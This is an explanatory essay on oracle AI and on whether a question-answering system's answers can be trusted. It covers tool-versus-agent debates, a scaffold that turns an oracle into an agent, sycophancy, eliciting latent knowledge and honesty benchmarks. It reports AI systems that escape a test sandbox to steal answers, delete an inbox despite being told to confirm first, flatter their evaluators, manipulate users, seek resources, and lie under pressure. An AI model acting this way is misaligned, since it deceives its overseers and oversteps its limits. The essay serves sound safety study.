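# Oracle AI: when is it safe to rely on the answers of a powerful question-answering system?

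## What is an oracle AI, and what must be true for its answers to be safe to use?

An oracle AI is a highly capable artificial intelligence that only answers questions. It controls no robots, bank accounts or laboratories, so it can affect the world only through its answers, and people decide what to do with them. Writers on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, have discussed the idea since at least 2005 as a more modest alternative to AI that acts on its own. A health ministry facing an epidemic could ask such a system how to stop it and keep the formal decisions about vaccines and quarantines in human hands. But if the ministry acts on an answer it could not have worked out itself, it hands over a good part of the decision to the system.

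### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The usual terms come from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. As Katja Grace (2014) summarizes it in *Superintelligence 15*, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-range. The ministry would ask an oracle which measures would end the epidemic. It would order a genie to end the epidemic, and the genie would buy the vaccines and close the schools. A sovereign charged with public health would act without waiting for an order. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a genie's jobs as limited in space, time and effort, but Bostrom thinks genies and sovereigns differ only slightly.

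Bostrom's remaining type, the tool, can overlap with the others. A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 16* quotes the book's definition: "A system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour." This definition is about how a system works inside, while the definition of an oracle is about what the system can do to the world. An oracle might therefore be a tool, like the pocket calculator that Bostrom offers as a narrow superhuman oracle. It might also be an agent that can only output answers, and that selects them for the outcomes they will bring about. Arbital's *Oracle* classifies oracles as genies, which in effect assumes that they are agents. Whether a powerful question-answerer could avoid having goals is disputed.

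Bostrom also argues, in Grace's summary, that each type could more or less imitate the others. People can ask an oracle for blueprints and build what it describes, and a genie can describe its plan before acting on it. Choosing an oracle therefore does not limit what people can bring about with it, but it does change when a person can say no and how much depends on that person.

"Oracle" has a different meaning in computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a machine can solve. There it means an imaginary black box that returns the correct answer to any instance of some problem in a single step, even if no computer program could solve that problem. A commenter on the Arbital entry complained about the clash. The complaint is fair, since the mathematical oracle is right by definition and a program running on real hardware can't be assumed to be right.

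### Where the idea came from

According to the LessWrong wiki page *Oracle AI*, Bostrom was the first to suggest the name. In December 2005, Michael Wilson, a member of the SL4 mailing list, called the idea Bostrom's preferred option. Bostrom (2005) replied in *Re: Passive AI* that "preferred" might be too strong, but that it seemed easier to specify the goal of answering questions within simple constraints than the goal of remaking the world as humanity would ideally want it. His example was an instruction to find the most accurate answer possible in five seconds, using only specified circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages. People could then ask for cancer drugs, or for advice on how to build more ambitious AI. Wilson had already pointed out that anyone who asks such a system for a plan of action lets it reshape the world through them.

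The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was harsher in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He did not deny that someone could build an oracle, but he argued that "answer questions the way the programmers meant them" sounds like a small request and actually requires solving most of the problem of making an AI share human values. For example, someone could ask for the code of an AI that always does the right thing, and a system that could answer correctly would already have to contain the solution.

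*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), the first long treatment of oracle AI, examined ways of confining and motivating an oracle. It concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous." A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, lists some of the risks, including that people remain open to manipulation and could come to depend on the system too heavily to switch it off. Yet it rates oracles as "strictly safer" than general AIs. It also argues that a safe oracle is easier to build than a safe AI that acts on its own, because people who agree on little else could agree on what a safe oracle is. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to put different values into an AI that acts, but all of them would want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately.

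That argument works best for questions of fact. A libertarian and a communist can agree on what would count as an accurate estimate of how fast a virus spreads. They are less likely to agree on the best way to stop it, because any plan trades deaths against lost wages and closed schools. LessWrong's page calls a system that answers "what ought we to do?" an advisor, and says that a safe advisor requires a full solution to the problem of human values. The ministry's question about stopping the epidemic sounds factual but is partly a request for advice.

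A present-day chatbot resembles an oracle in that a person types a question and gets text back. But developers first train it to predict human writing, and many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings determine which outputs the training favors. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rewards outputs for their effects on the evaluators, and an answer can please an evaluator without being right. Chatbots have also become the interface to systems that act. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes agents that send email, deploy code and move money through real accounts. It also reports that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model, which its developers had given a hacking test in an isolated environment, got onto the internet and broke into another company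 to steal the answers. Developers who want a system that only answers questions have to enforce that restriction, because a text interface does not prevent the system from acting.

### Honesty, truth and probability

An answer is honest if it matches what the system believes, and truthful if it is correct about the world. Suppose a laboratory's mislabeled samples lead the oracle to conclude that the disease spreads through food when it spreads through water. If the oracle reports that conclusion, its answer is honest but false. If it names water only because the minister seems to favor that theory, its answer is dishonest but happens to be true. Bengio and colleagues use "honest" in a wider sense, for a predictor that is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic," but they too allow an honest system to be mistaken. The narrow sense is more useful for finding faults, since a system can report its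 beliefs faithfully and still be badly overconfident.

On the standard view, an oracle should believe the posterior, which is the probability a claim deserves once prior assumptions are combined with the available evidence. Suppose past outbreaks suggest a 20% chance that contaminated water is the source of a new one. Investigators then find that cases cluster around one well, a pattern with an 80% chance of appearing if water is to blame and a 10% chance if it is not. The probability that water is to blame and the cluster appears is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the probability that water is not to blame and the cluster still appears is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The posterior for water is therefore 0.16 / 0.24, or about 67%. With a prior of 5%, the same cluster gives a posterior of only about 30%. An oracle can thus calculate perfectly and still mislead. Bengio and colleagues, who want to train a predictor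 to approximate the posterior, say that a bad prior or too little data can make the posterior itself wrong.

Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. Of the claims to which a calibrated oracle gives a 70% probability, about 70% turn out true, and likewise at other levels. Calibration alone doesn't make the answers useful. If 20 of 100 districts will have an outbreak, an oracle that gives every district a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the ministry decide where to send doctors. A second oracle is just as well calibrated and far more useful if it gives 90% to 20 districts, of which 18 have outbreaks, and 2.5% to the other 80, of which 2 do.

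A proper scoring rule rewards forecasts so that a forecaster gets the highest expected reward by reporting its real belief. The simplest example is squared error, used as a penalty. A forecaster that announces probability *q* receives a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it does not. If it believes the chance is 70%, its expected penalty is 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*². That is 0.21 if it announces 70%, 0.25 if it announces 50% or 90%, and 0.30 if it announces 100%. For any belief *p*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so it minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its real belief.

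Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster's expected penalty is 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Squared error also favors the more informative of the two oracles above, whose average penalty over the 100 districts is 0.0375, compared with 0.16 for the one that says 20% everywhere. All these calculations assume that announcing a forecast doesn't change the chance of the event.

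### What the ministry has to assume

Safety here means safety for an asker with decent purposes. Misuse is a separate problem, and a faultless oracle may make it worse. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) give an example in which two rivals each search one of two places for a treasure, and split it if both find it. With no information, each expects half the treasure. If an oracle tells only one of them where to look, that player expects three quarters. If both can hear the oracle, each again expects half, so the advice doesn't help the deserving player. They also prove a stronger result for a broad class of games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If public advice always lets a defender work out her best strategy, it also lets the attacker work out his, provided he can compute anything she can and can solve systems of linear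 equations.

Now suppose the ministry asks in good faith, "How can we stop this epidemic?" and intends to act on the answer. It is relying on five assumptions.

1. The answer is honest. If it is not, the ministry may spend its budget on a drug that the oracle called promising and privately gave a 20% chance of working.

2. The oracle takes the question as the ministry meant it. If it does not, the ministry may adopt a plan that brings recorded cases down to zero by ending the testing program.

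3. The answer is complete, in the sense that it includes everything that would change what the ministry decides to do. Without that, the ministry may give a vaccine that does stop transmission to pregnant women, whom it would have exempted had the answer mentioned the danger to them.

4. Errors in the answer stay small in their effects. If the oracle estimates that each patient infects 0.95 others and the true figure is 1.05, the ministry may relax its controls expecting 100 new cases to dwindle to about 36 after twenty rounds of infection, and get about 265.

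5. The oracle did not choose the answer for its consequences. If it did, the ministry's staff may find themselves carrying out a policy that nobody in the ministry picked, because the oracle selected its forecast for the reaction the forecast would provoke.

The last assumption is that the oracle does not use its answers to steer events. It is the easiest to misread, because the ministry wants the answer to have consequences. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that people consult an oracle because they want its answers to influence them, so an answer becomes one of the causes of the events it describes. A forecast that hospitals will overflow might send frightened people to the hospitals, while a reassuring forecast might keep them at home, and either could then prove correct. Accuracy therefore does not determine which forecast to issue, and a capable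 system could use that freedom to steer what happens.

Honesty comes first on the list because the ministry can use it to repair some of the other failures. It can ask how the oracle understood the question, or which facts might change the ministry's mind, and an honest oracle will give usable replies, while a dishonest one can leave something out again to conceal its first omission. But even with an honest system, follow-up questions can't fix everything. Grace makes this point about genies that preview their plans. If a system is wrong about what people value, and has no information about where it is wrong, it cannot pick out the details of a long and complicated future that would alarm them. The ministry's oracle might leave out the worst side effect of a plan because nothing in its model of the ministry marks that side effect as important.

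## Can a system answer hard questions without having goals of its own?

The surest way to keep an oracle from steering events through its answers would be to build it without goals. Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a system able to answer hard questions must have goals, because finding the answers requires one, which leads to others.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Good answers are rare among possible answers. Suppose the ministry asks for a 50-letter genetic sequence that would work as part of a vaccine. With four letters possible at each position, there are 4⁵⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁰. If a million of them would work, a random guess succeeds about once in 10²⁴ tries. A system that regularly returns a working sequence must contain some process that can find such rare sequences, which Yudkowsky calls optimization.

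The steps before the answer need optimization too. The system has to decide what to study, how to condense what it learns and which methods to try. If it rewrites its own code, it also has to decide which changes to keep. So the goal of answering questions creates subgoals, such as getting more information. Yudkowsky thinks people overlook this because they don't notice their own effort. Someone who hears "What time is it?" and replies "7:30" doesn't feel that they wanted anything, although they bought a watch to tell the time and turned their head to look at it.

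The last step is that a powerful optimizer is dangerous if it doesn't share human values, even if it aims only to answer questions. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the optimizer fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easy questions. LessWrong's page on oracles gives another example, which is not in the 2008 essay. An oracle might turn all the matter around it into computers, killing everyone in the process, because more computing power would help it form correct beliefs.

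Forbidding side effects is hard. Yudkowsky considers an oracle that gets an infinite penalty for affecting the world other than by talking to its programmers. But even a spinning hard drive moves nearby objects slightly, so every option gets the infinite penalty and the rule can't rank one above another.

### From searching to wanting

Answering hard questions clearly takes a search, but it is doubtful that a system that searches for answers must also have goals about the world. A chess program examines millions of positions and picks the move with the best score. It would win more often on a faster computer, but it never acts to get one, because its options are chess moves and its score depends only on the board. A system will seek resources only if its options include a way to get them, it can predict that they would help, and it chooses its outputs based on their consequences.

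A very capable oracle would easily meet the first two conditions. It would know what a data center is, and it could output text that might persuade someone to build one. Whether it meets the third depends on how it selects answers. One oracle might give the answer it currently considers most likely to be correct, while another gives whatever output will lead to the most correct answers over the coming year. If the ministry asks which protein to target, the first oracle names a protein. The second might get more answers right over the year by exaggerating the uncertainty so that the ministry buys it more hardware. Only the second is an agent, but the two could get identical scores on an ordinary accuracy test, where the answers have no consequences.

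Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that an oracle must optimize, but not that it must optimize the world. It still gives us reason not to assume that an oracle's optimization is harmless. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) expect most oracles to have a motive to manipulate their users. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Bengio, is trying to train a predictor without such a motive.

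In a published email exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, suggested a useful test, which is to consider what an oracle would do if asked an extremely hard question, such as whether a certain program will ever stop running. An oracle designed to work for a fixed time on fixed hardware would report its best estimate when the time ran out. But if an oracle prefers a future in which the question has an answer, it has a reason to keep working and look for more hardware, and its designers would have to explain what stops it.

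### Tool AI

Tallinn's correspondent was Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He made the best-known case for AI without goals in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* contains the relevant part, which uses Google Maps as its model. Google Maps scores possible routes, shows the best one and lets the user ask for another. It has no overall quantity to maximize, so nothing would lead it to trick anybody.

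Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an agent by what each does after calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given a set of data. The agent carries out the action, while the tool summarizes the calculation for a person. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. The tool also treats its data as fixed, and if more data would help, it recommends collecting more. Karnofsky contrasted this with "Oracle AI," by which the Singularity Institute seemed to mean an agent locked in a box. In the terms used here, such a tool is an oracle that isn't an agent.

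In the earlier emails, Karnofsky had sketched the program. It turns the user's request into a scoring rule, goes through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each and reports the action with the highest score. Only the prediction function would need to do anything that people and computers could not already do. That function worried Tallinn, who called it a rug that hides all the potential problems. Karnofsky answered that people predict the results of actions all the time without performing them.

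Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) objected that no program can go through all possible actions. Even a route planner considers only some routes, so its recommendation depends partly on which ones its method finds easily. For harder problems, finding a good method takes research. Computer scientists needed 30 years to prove that some positions of the Rubik's Cube take at least 20 moves to solve, and then to write a program that solves any position in at most 20. An oracle that did better would have to invent algorithms and write code, and its designers could no longer tell what it was searching for just by reading the few lines they had written.

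The more damaging objection concerns the word "report." Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could justify a move only with a tree of billions of possible continuations. A tool that explains a complicated plan therefore has to choose what to tell the user. If it chooses the explanation that will have the best effect on the user's beliefs, it is selecting its output for an outcome. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter in which a patient asks a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that death is certain and close. The patient then commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

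A tool can avoid choosing what to tell each user by explaining everything in a fixed format. Google Maps draws the same kind of line on the same kind of map for everyone, so it doesn't need to predict how a user will react. But this works for a drive across town because people already know how to read a map. A plan to vaccinate a country, explained in a fixed format, might run to ten thousand pages that nobody at the health ministry could digest. The ministry would want a summary written for it, and the system would then have to choose what to tell it.

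### Kinds of oracle

Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of the Singularity Institute, drew on a draft by Daniel Dewey to divide oracles into those with goals and those without. In LessWrong's summary of the taxonomy, the first group are "True Oracular AIs" and the second are "Oracular non-AIs," because an AI is defined as having goals. This definition doesn't show how capable a system without goals could be. Karnofsky complained about the same habit in other writers, who defined AI as having goals and then concluded that AI would have them.

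The second group contains the advisor, which works out what people ought to do, and two other types. A question-answerer gathers data and answers a particular question, such as how many hospital beds a city will need in March. A predictor takes a body of data and returns a probability for each way the data might continue. According to the taxonomy, a question-answerer may be hard to tell apart from an advisor. This is a fair concern, because one system can fill all three roles. A language model that has only learned to predict text is a predictor. If someone puts a question at the start of the text, it becomes a question-answerer, and if the question is "What should the ministry do?", it becomes an advisor.

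The taxonomy sets a stricter safety condition for oracles with goals. Because answers alone can change the world a great deal, such an oracle is safe only if its goals fully match human ones, and anyone who could build it could build a friendly agent instead. Armstrong, however, argues that libertarians and communists would want the same oracle. If people with opposed values can agree on its specification, most of those values can't be in it, so it should be shorter than the specification of a safe AI that acts.

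An oracle's specification is probably shorter, but "answer accurately" still involves some values. Suppose someone asks how to minimize the number of human deaths from now on. Sterilizing everyone is an accurate answer, because people who are never born never die, and an oracle needs some knowledge of human values to recognize that the asker would hate it. People also disagree about what other people's oracles should do. A libertarian and a communist may want the same things from their own oracles, but each would like the other's to refuse certain questions. And a short specification can still be hard to build into a machine. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* has good grounds for calling an oracle safer than a general AI if the alternative is the same system without the box. It doesn't follow that an oracle is safer than an agent designed with more care.

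Armstrong thought tools were only slightly safer than agents and that an oracle was the more sensible route. *Tools versus agents* (2012) gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and finds two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. A tool would at least show both plans to a person before anything happened.

### How a few lines of code turn an oracle into an agent

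Suppose the ministry has an oracle that is honest, has no goals and keeps no memory from one question to the next. A programmer there writes this:

```
record = "Goal: end the epidemic within a year."
repeat until the goal is met:
    step   = oracle(record + "What should be done next?")
    result = execute(step)
    record = record + step + result
```

Code that sends questions to a model and acts on the answers is called a scaffold. On the first pass, the oracle answers that the ministry should order 200,000 test kits, and the program places the order. The supplier refuses because the ministry owes it money. The program adds the refusal to the record and asks again, and the oracle answers that the quickest fix is to pay the debt from the road repair budget. The program pays it. By the third pass, the kits are on their way, but the program has spent road repair money without anyone at the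 ministry deciding to do so.

The oracle has only answered questions, perhaps all of them correctly. But the whole system is an agent, because it chooses each action to advance the goal. The loop keeps it running, the record serves as its memory, and the oracle provides the intelligence. A person typed the goal in the first line, and the system can sacrifice anything that line leaves out. An oracle can therefore fully satisfy the ministry's fifth assumption and still be the main component of a system that violates it.

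One more line of code could make the program wait for an official's approval before each step. Another could make it ask the oracle whether the minister would object to the step if she understood it, which is a useful check if the oracle is honest and knows what she cares about. Both lines are easy to add or remove.

Tallinn raised this problem in 2011, using the example of a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries an oracle about which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would probably be easy, but expected people to do it only once they were very confident that it was safe. He wrote that hooking Google Maps up to one's car was neither easy nor tempting. Tallinn thought there was probably less than a 1% chance that the first general AI would be such a tool, have no side effects and never help to build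 another kind of AI.

People have already built systems that act as well as answer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes coding agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI, which write programs and also run them. His blog also quotes a user who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete an inbox. The user couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. The model can fail to follow an instruction to ask first, because the instruction is only part of its input, whereas an approval step in the scaffold (the software that runs the model) applies whatever the model outputs.

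An oracle might also recommend that its user turn it into an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong points out that the best plan for almost any goal makes full use of the user's resources, and that the most powerful of these may be the AI itself. "Turn me into an agent with that goal" would then rank near the top of the oracle's suggestions, even if the system has no wish to be free. A less explicit plan could have the same effect by arranging for people to consult the oracle constantly and always follow its advice. This worry applies much more to open-ended requests for plans than to a question about last week's case numbers.

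### Why agents tend to win

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that people will choose agents over tools for two reasons. The first is economic. People want a task done and not only advice on how to do it, and a human who has to review the advice before anything happens soon becomes the slowest part of the process. If an analysis and its human review each take an hour, making the analysis a hundred times faster reduces the total only from 120 minutes to 60.6, while also dropping the review would reduce it to 0.6. The reviewer may also stop improving the results. In chess tournaments that allowed computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves, but by about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the opposing team's human had made a mistake.

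Gwern's second reason is that agents will be more intelligent, even at answering questions. An agent can always do what a tool does by taking no action except to answer, so with enough training the best agent should at least match the best tool. It does better wherever choosing what to look at helps. Suppose a water main has 1,023 sampling points, and the water is clean up to a leak and contaminated after it. An investigator who repeatedly tests the middle of the stretch that must contain the leak finds it in ten tests. Someone who has to choose every test in advance needs all 1,023 to be sure of finding it. One of Gwern's examples is AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind. It first learned to predict human players' moves, and it became superhuman only after playing against itself and learning from its wins and losses.

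However, the argument doesn't separate choices about how to think from actions meant to change the world. Many of Gwern's examples are choices inside a computation or a training run, such as which part of an image to examine closely or how long to work on a problem. A system can make such choices very well without having goals for the outside world, as the chess program does. Even the water tests don't require an agent, since an oracle could name each test and leave the sampling to the ministry. The capability half is therefore a good reason to expect that oracles will direct their own thinking, but a weaker reason to expect that they must pursue outcomes.

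Developments of the last few years support parts of both positions. Language models acquired very broad abilities by predicting a fixed body of text, which is closer to Karnofsky's picture of general AI than to Gwern's. But according to a later note in Gwern's essay, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could already imitate agents after that training alone, because so much human writing is by people trying to get something done. Developers of the leading models of 2025 and 2026 have added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, on tasks such as mathematics and programming. These models reason at length before they answer, and many also search the web or run code, much as Gwern expected.

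*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AIs become more driven as training makes them more effective. It also notes that companies are trying to build agents because customers want them. The second point strongly supports the economic half of Gwern's argument, but it weakens the evidence for the first point. If developers train for agency on purpose, their models' agency doesn't show how much would have appeared in a system trained only to answer questions.

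### What a safe oracle would do for everyone else

Even a perfect oracle wouldn't stop other people from building a dangerous agent, and it might help them. Karnofsky called a superhuman tool enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. *llms as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people will build agents anyway, and that the better language models are at planning by then, the stronger those agents will be. The post suggests that it might be better to speed up work on agents and slow down improvements in planning, so that the first influential agents arrive while they are still weak. Speeding up agents would also leave less time for an oracle to help people prepare.

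The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019), defended oracles against the objection that they can't compete. He argued that every safe design will be less powerful than some unsafe one, so people will eventually have to agree not to build the unsafe one. Byrnes thought an agreement to stop at oracles would be easier to keep than most. A rogue employee could remove the safeguards from a cautious agent fairly quickly, but turning an oracle into an agent should take more work. The rule that "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen" would also be simple enough for outsiders to check.

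The first of these hopes looks optimistic, because the scaffold above turned an oracle into a basic agent in five lines, though making it a good agent may take real work. The rule about pixels has a similar weakness. A screen can show instructions that a person follows without thinking, and an inspector who looks only at the machine would find nothing wrong. One commenter added that a company under competitive pressure would insist that its latest upgrade was still narrow AI, so the rule didn't apply. Byrnes replied that the rule only had to be easier to enforce than the alternatives. In 2022 he added a note that the post had errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

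The best answer to the objection is that an oracle could help its owners design a safer agent or a better oracle. Karnofsky thought a tool might be so useful for this that it would make all earlier work on friendly AI irrelevant. If researchers ask it outright for the code of a safe AI, Yudkowsky's complaint that the question contains the whole problem applies again. But they could ask for less, such as a situation in which a proposed design would deceive its operators, and then test the design in that situation. This work takes time, and meanwhile anyone else with access to the oracle could put it in a loop and give it a goal. How much the oracle helps the world therefore depends heavily on who else can ask it questions and how long its owners can keep it to themselves.

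## How could we know that the system says what it believes?

An oracle can help its owners design a safer AI, or help the ministry stop an epidemic, only if it reports what it believes. When people already know the answer, they can catch a false reply, though they still have to work out whether the oracle lied or made a mistake. But an oracle is most useful when people don't know the answer, and then they may be unable to tell a lie from the truth.

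### Why training favors what evaluators think

Evaluators who rate a model's answers during training can reward only what they think is correct. Suppose a model knows the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, while the evaluators are right on 98% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. If the model always reports what it believes, the evaluators will approve those same percentages of its answers. If it predicts what the evaluators think, they will approve nearly all of its answers to both. Honesty therefore lowers the model's approval rate by about 2 percentage points on the easy questions and 30 on the hard ones, so the incentive to say what the evaluators think grows as questions become harder for them to judge.

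The calculation assumes that the model can predict the evaluators' mistakes. The model can't predict random slips, but many mistakes follow a pattern. For example, all the evaluators may have learned the same outdated theory of how a disease spreads.

The most familiar result is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) traces it to training on human approval, because flattering text often scores better than true text. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that language models change their answers to suit different audiences. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* includes a satirical dialogue with a model that predicts what people will believe. When someone asks it for a superintelligent insight, it answers that all problems come from the questioner's outgroup, which delights the questioner.

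The ministry could test for sycophancy by asking the same question twice, once with a remark that the minister suspects contaminated food and once without. A changed answer would be a warning but not proof of dishonesty, since the minister may know something that an honest oracle should take into account. It would be much more suspicious if the oracle told one official that the cause was food and another that it was water, each time with great confidence.

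### The diamond and the camera

A model can also repeat its evaluators' beliefs without flattering anyone. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described this problem, now known as ELK, with a story about a diamond.

In the story, an AI controls a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. Its main part is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage they like best. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to judge by the footage alone. One sequence might let a thief put a screen showing an image of the diamond in front of the camera and walk off with the real one. The footage would look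 perfect, and people would approve it.

The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show once the screen was up. The system therefore has latent knowledge of the fact that would change people's minds. If they could ask "Is the diamond still in the vault?" and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how it worked. More cameras would help too, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want safety to depend on owners installing sensors faster than the security system found ways around them.

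The obvious method is to add a second output, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. Developers train the reporter on cases where people are sure what happened, including some with clumsy tampering, and hope it will also answer honestly when the tampering is too clever for people to notice.

To show how this can go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables used to calculate probabilities, with arrows showing which variables depend directly on which. The people's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack." The predictor's net might have only variables for what is at each point in space. One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, searches those points for the diamond and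 reports which of the people's options fits. Another, the *human simulator*, takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and reports what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The guards stop the thief | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No |
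| The thief takes it after taping a crooked photo over the lens | No | No |
| The thief takes it behind a flawless fake image | No | Yes |

Developers can reliably label only the first three cases. The two reporters give the same answers on those cases and so get the same scores, which means the training data can't determine which reporter the developers end up with. If cases like the fourth are included by mistake, evaluators will label them "yes," and the human simulator will score higher than the other reporter.

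The human simulator can give false answers without any wish to deceive or any goal concerning the diamond, so removing an oracle's goals would not be enough to make it honest.

### Two repairs that fail

Christiano and colleagues test ideas in a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who looks for a case in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. The case only has to be possible. This standard is much stricter than the usual one in engineering, and they chose it because a method that works on today's models might fail on stronger ones with little warning.

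One proposal is to get labels from somebody who knows the truth, by having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool colleagues who are watching. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observers check only for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and conclude that the diamond is safe. The operator labels the case a theft, so a reporter that simulates the observers gets it wrong.

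The breaker replies with a better simulator, which works out what a person would conclude after checking all 100 flaws. It detects every trick the operator can devise, so it again scores as well as the direct translator. But it would miss an attack that relied on physics no human knows, such as a new way to corrupt a computer's memory. AI assistants could teach the operator some of that physics, but training assistants that can explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing power than training the predictor did. Until they can explain all of it, a reporter can get a perfect score by simulating a person with assistants.

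Another proposal is to penalize complex reporters. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, so this penalty might lead developers to an honest reporter.

This fails if the dictionary is longer than the model of human reasoning. Suppose that model takes a million lines. A dictionary for a predictor with roughly human concepts might take ten thousand, so the penalty would favor honesty. If the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms, or in concepts people have no words for, the dictionary might take ten million lines, and the penalty would favor the human simulator. The repair therefore works best on systems with concepts like ours, where it is probably least needed.

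The Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for better ideas in early 2022. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. One prizewinning idea concerned a thief who raises the screen faster on each attempt. The camera catches the first nine attempts but not the tenth. The human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe" although the world has barely changed, so developers could penalize reporters whose answers jump suddenly. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting "not" hardly changes such a description but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too. ARC had a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals.

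### What the impossibility theorem proves

Christiano and colleagues expected either significant progress toward a solution or a clear understanding of the difficulty by the end of 2022. A precise statement of the difficulty took longer. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) represent the training setup as a diagram of facts, answers and rewards, with arrows showing which influences which. They count an answer as honest if it names the possibility the system considers most likely.

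In suitable environments, a system that is capable enough and has the information it needs will be right whenever it is honest, so evaluators who mark answers accurately reward honesty. But if the evaluators make mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every system that earns the maximum reward in all circumstances is dishonest, because it simulates the evaluators to predict which answers they will reward.

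The main theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some outside it. Suppose an engineer labels computer programs as correct or faulty, and gets every label in the training set right. One model learns to predict whether a program is correct, and another learns to predict what the engineer would say. They give the same answers on every training program and differ only on programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the training method doesn't favor one kind of model over the other when both do equally well in training, it may produce either one.

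The paper's title suggests a stronger result than the paper proves. Friedl and colleagues proved that such training can't guarantee honesty, but not that it will produce a simulator, or how likely that is. In practice, the standard training algorithm finds some solutions much more easily than others, so someone who believes that networks naturally learn to report what they represent can accept every step of the proof. The proof also doesn't cover methods that inspect a model's internal workings. It does apply to systems without goals, and Friedl and colleagues give Bengio's proposed predictor as an example.

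*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an attempt to use a model's tendency to generalize. Developers train the model under evaluators of different quality, telling it each time how good the evaluator is, and then ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would reward. The model can extrapolate from how the rewarded answers change as evaluators improve. But nobody can supply the ideal evaluator's labels, so training still can't distinguish a model that extrapolates to the truth from one that gives the answers the best evaluator used in training would reward.

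### Measuring lies under pressure

Experiments can partly answer how often models contradict what they believe. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separated lies from errors by first finding out what a model believes. Each of their 1,500 test cases concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers ask about it neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief.

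The researchers also put the model in a situation that rewards saying something other than what it believes. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK, which include requests to continue a draft containing falsehoods and chances to stand by an earlier lie. Another language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares it with the model's belief. A reply counts as a lie only if it contradicts that belief, so evasive replies are not counted.

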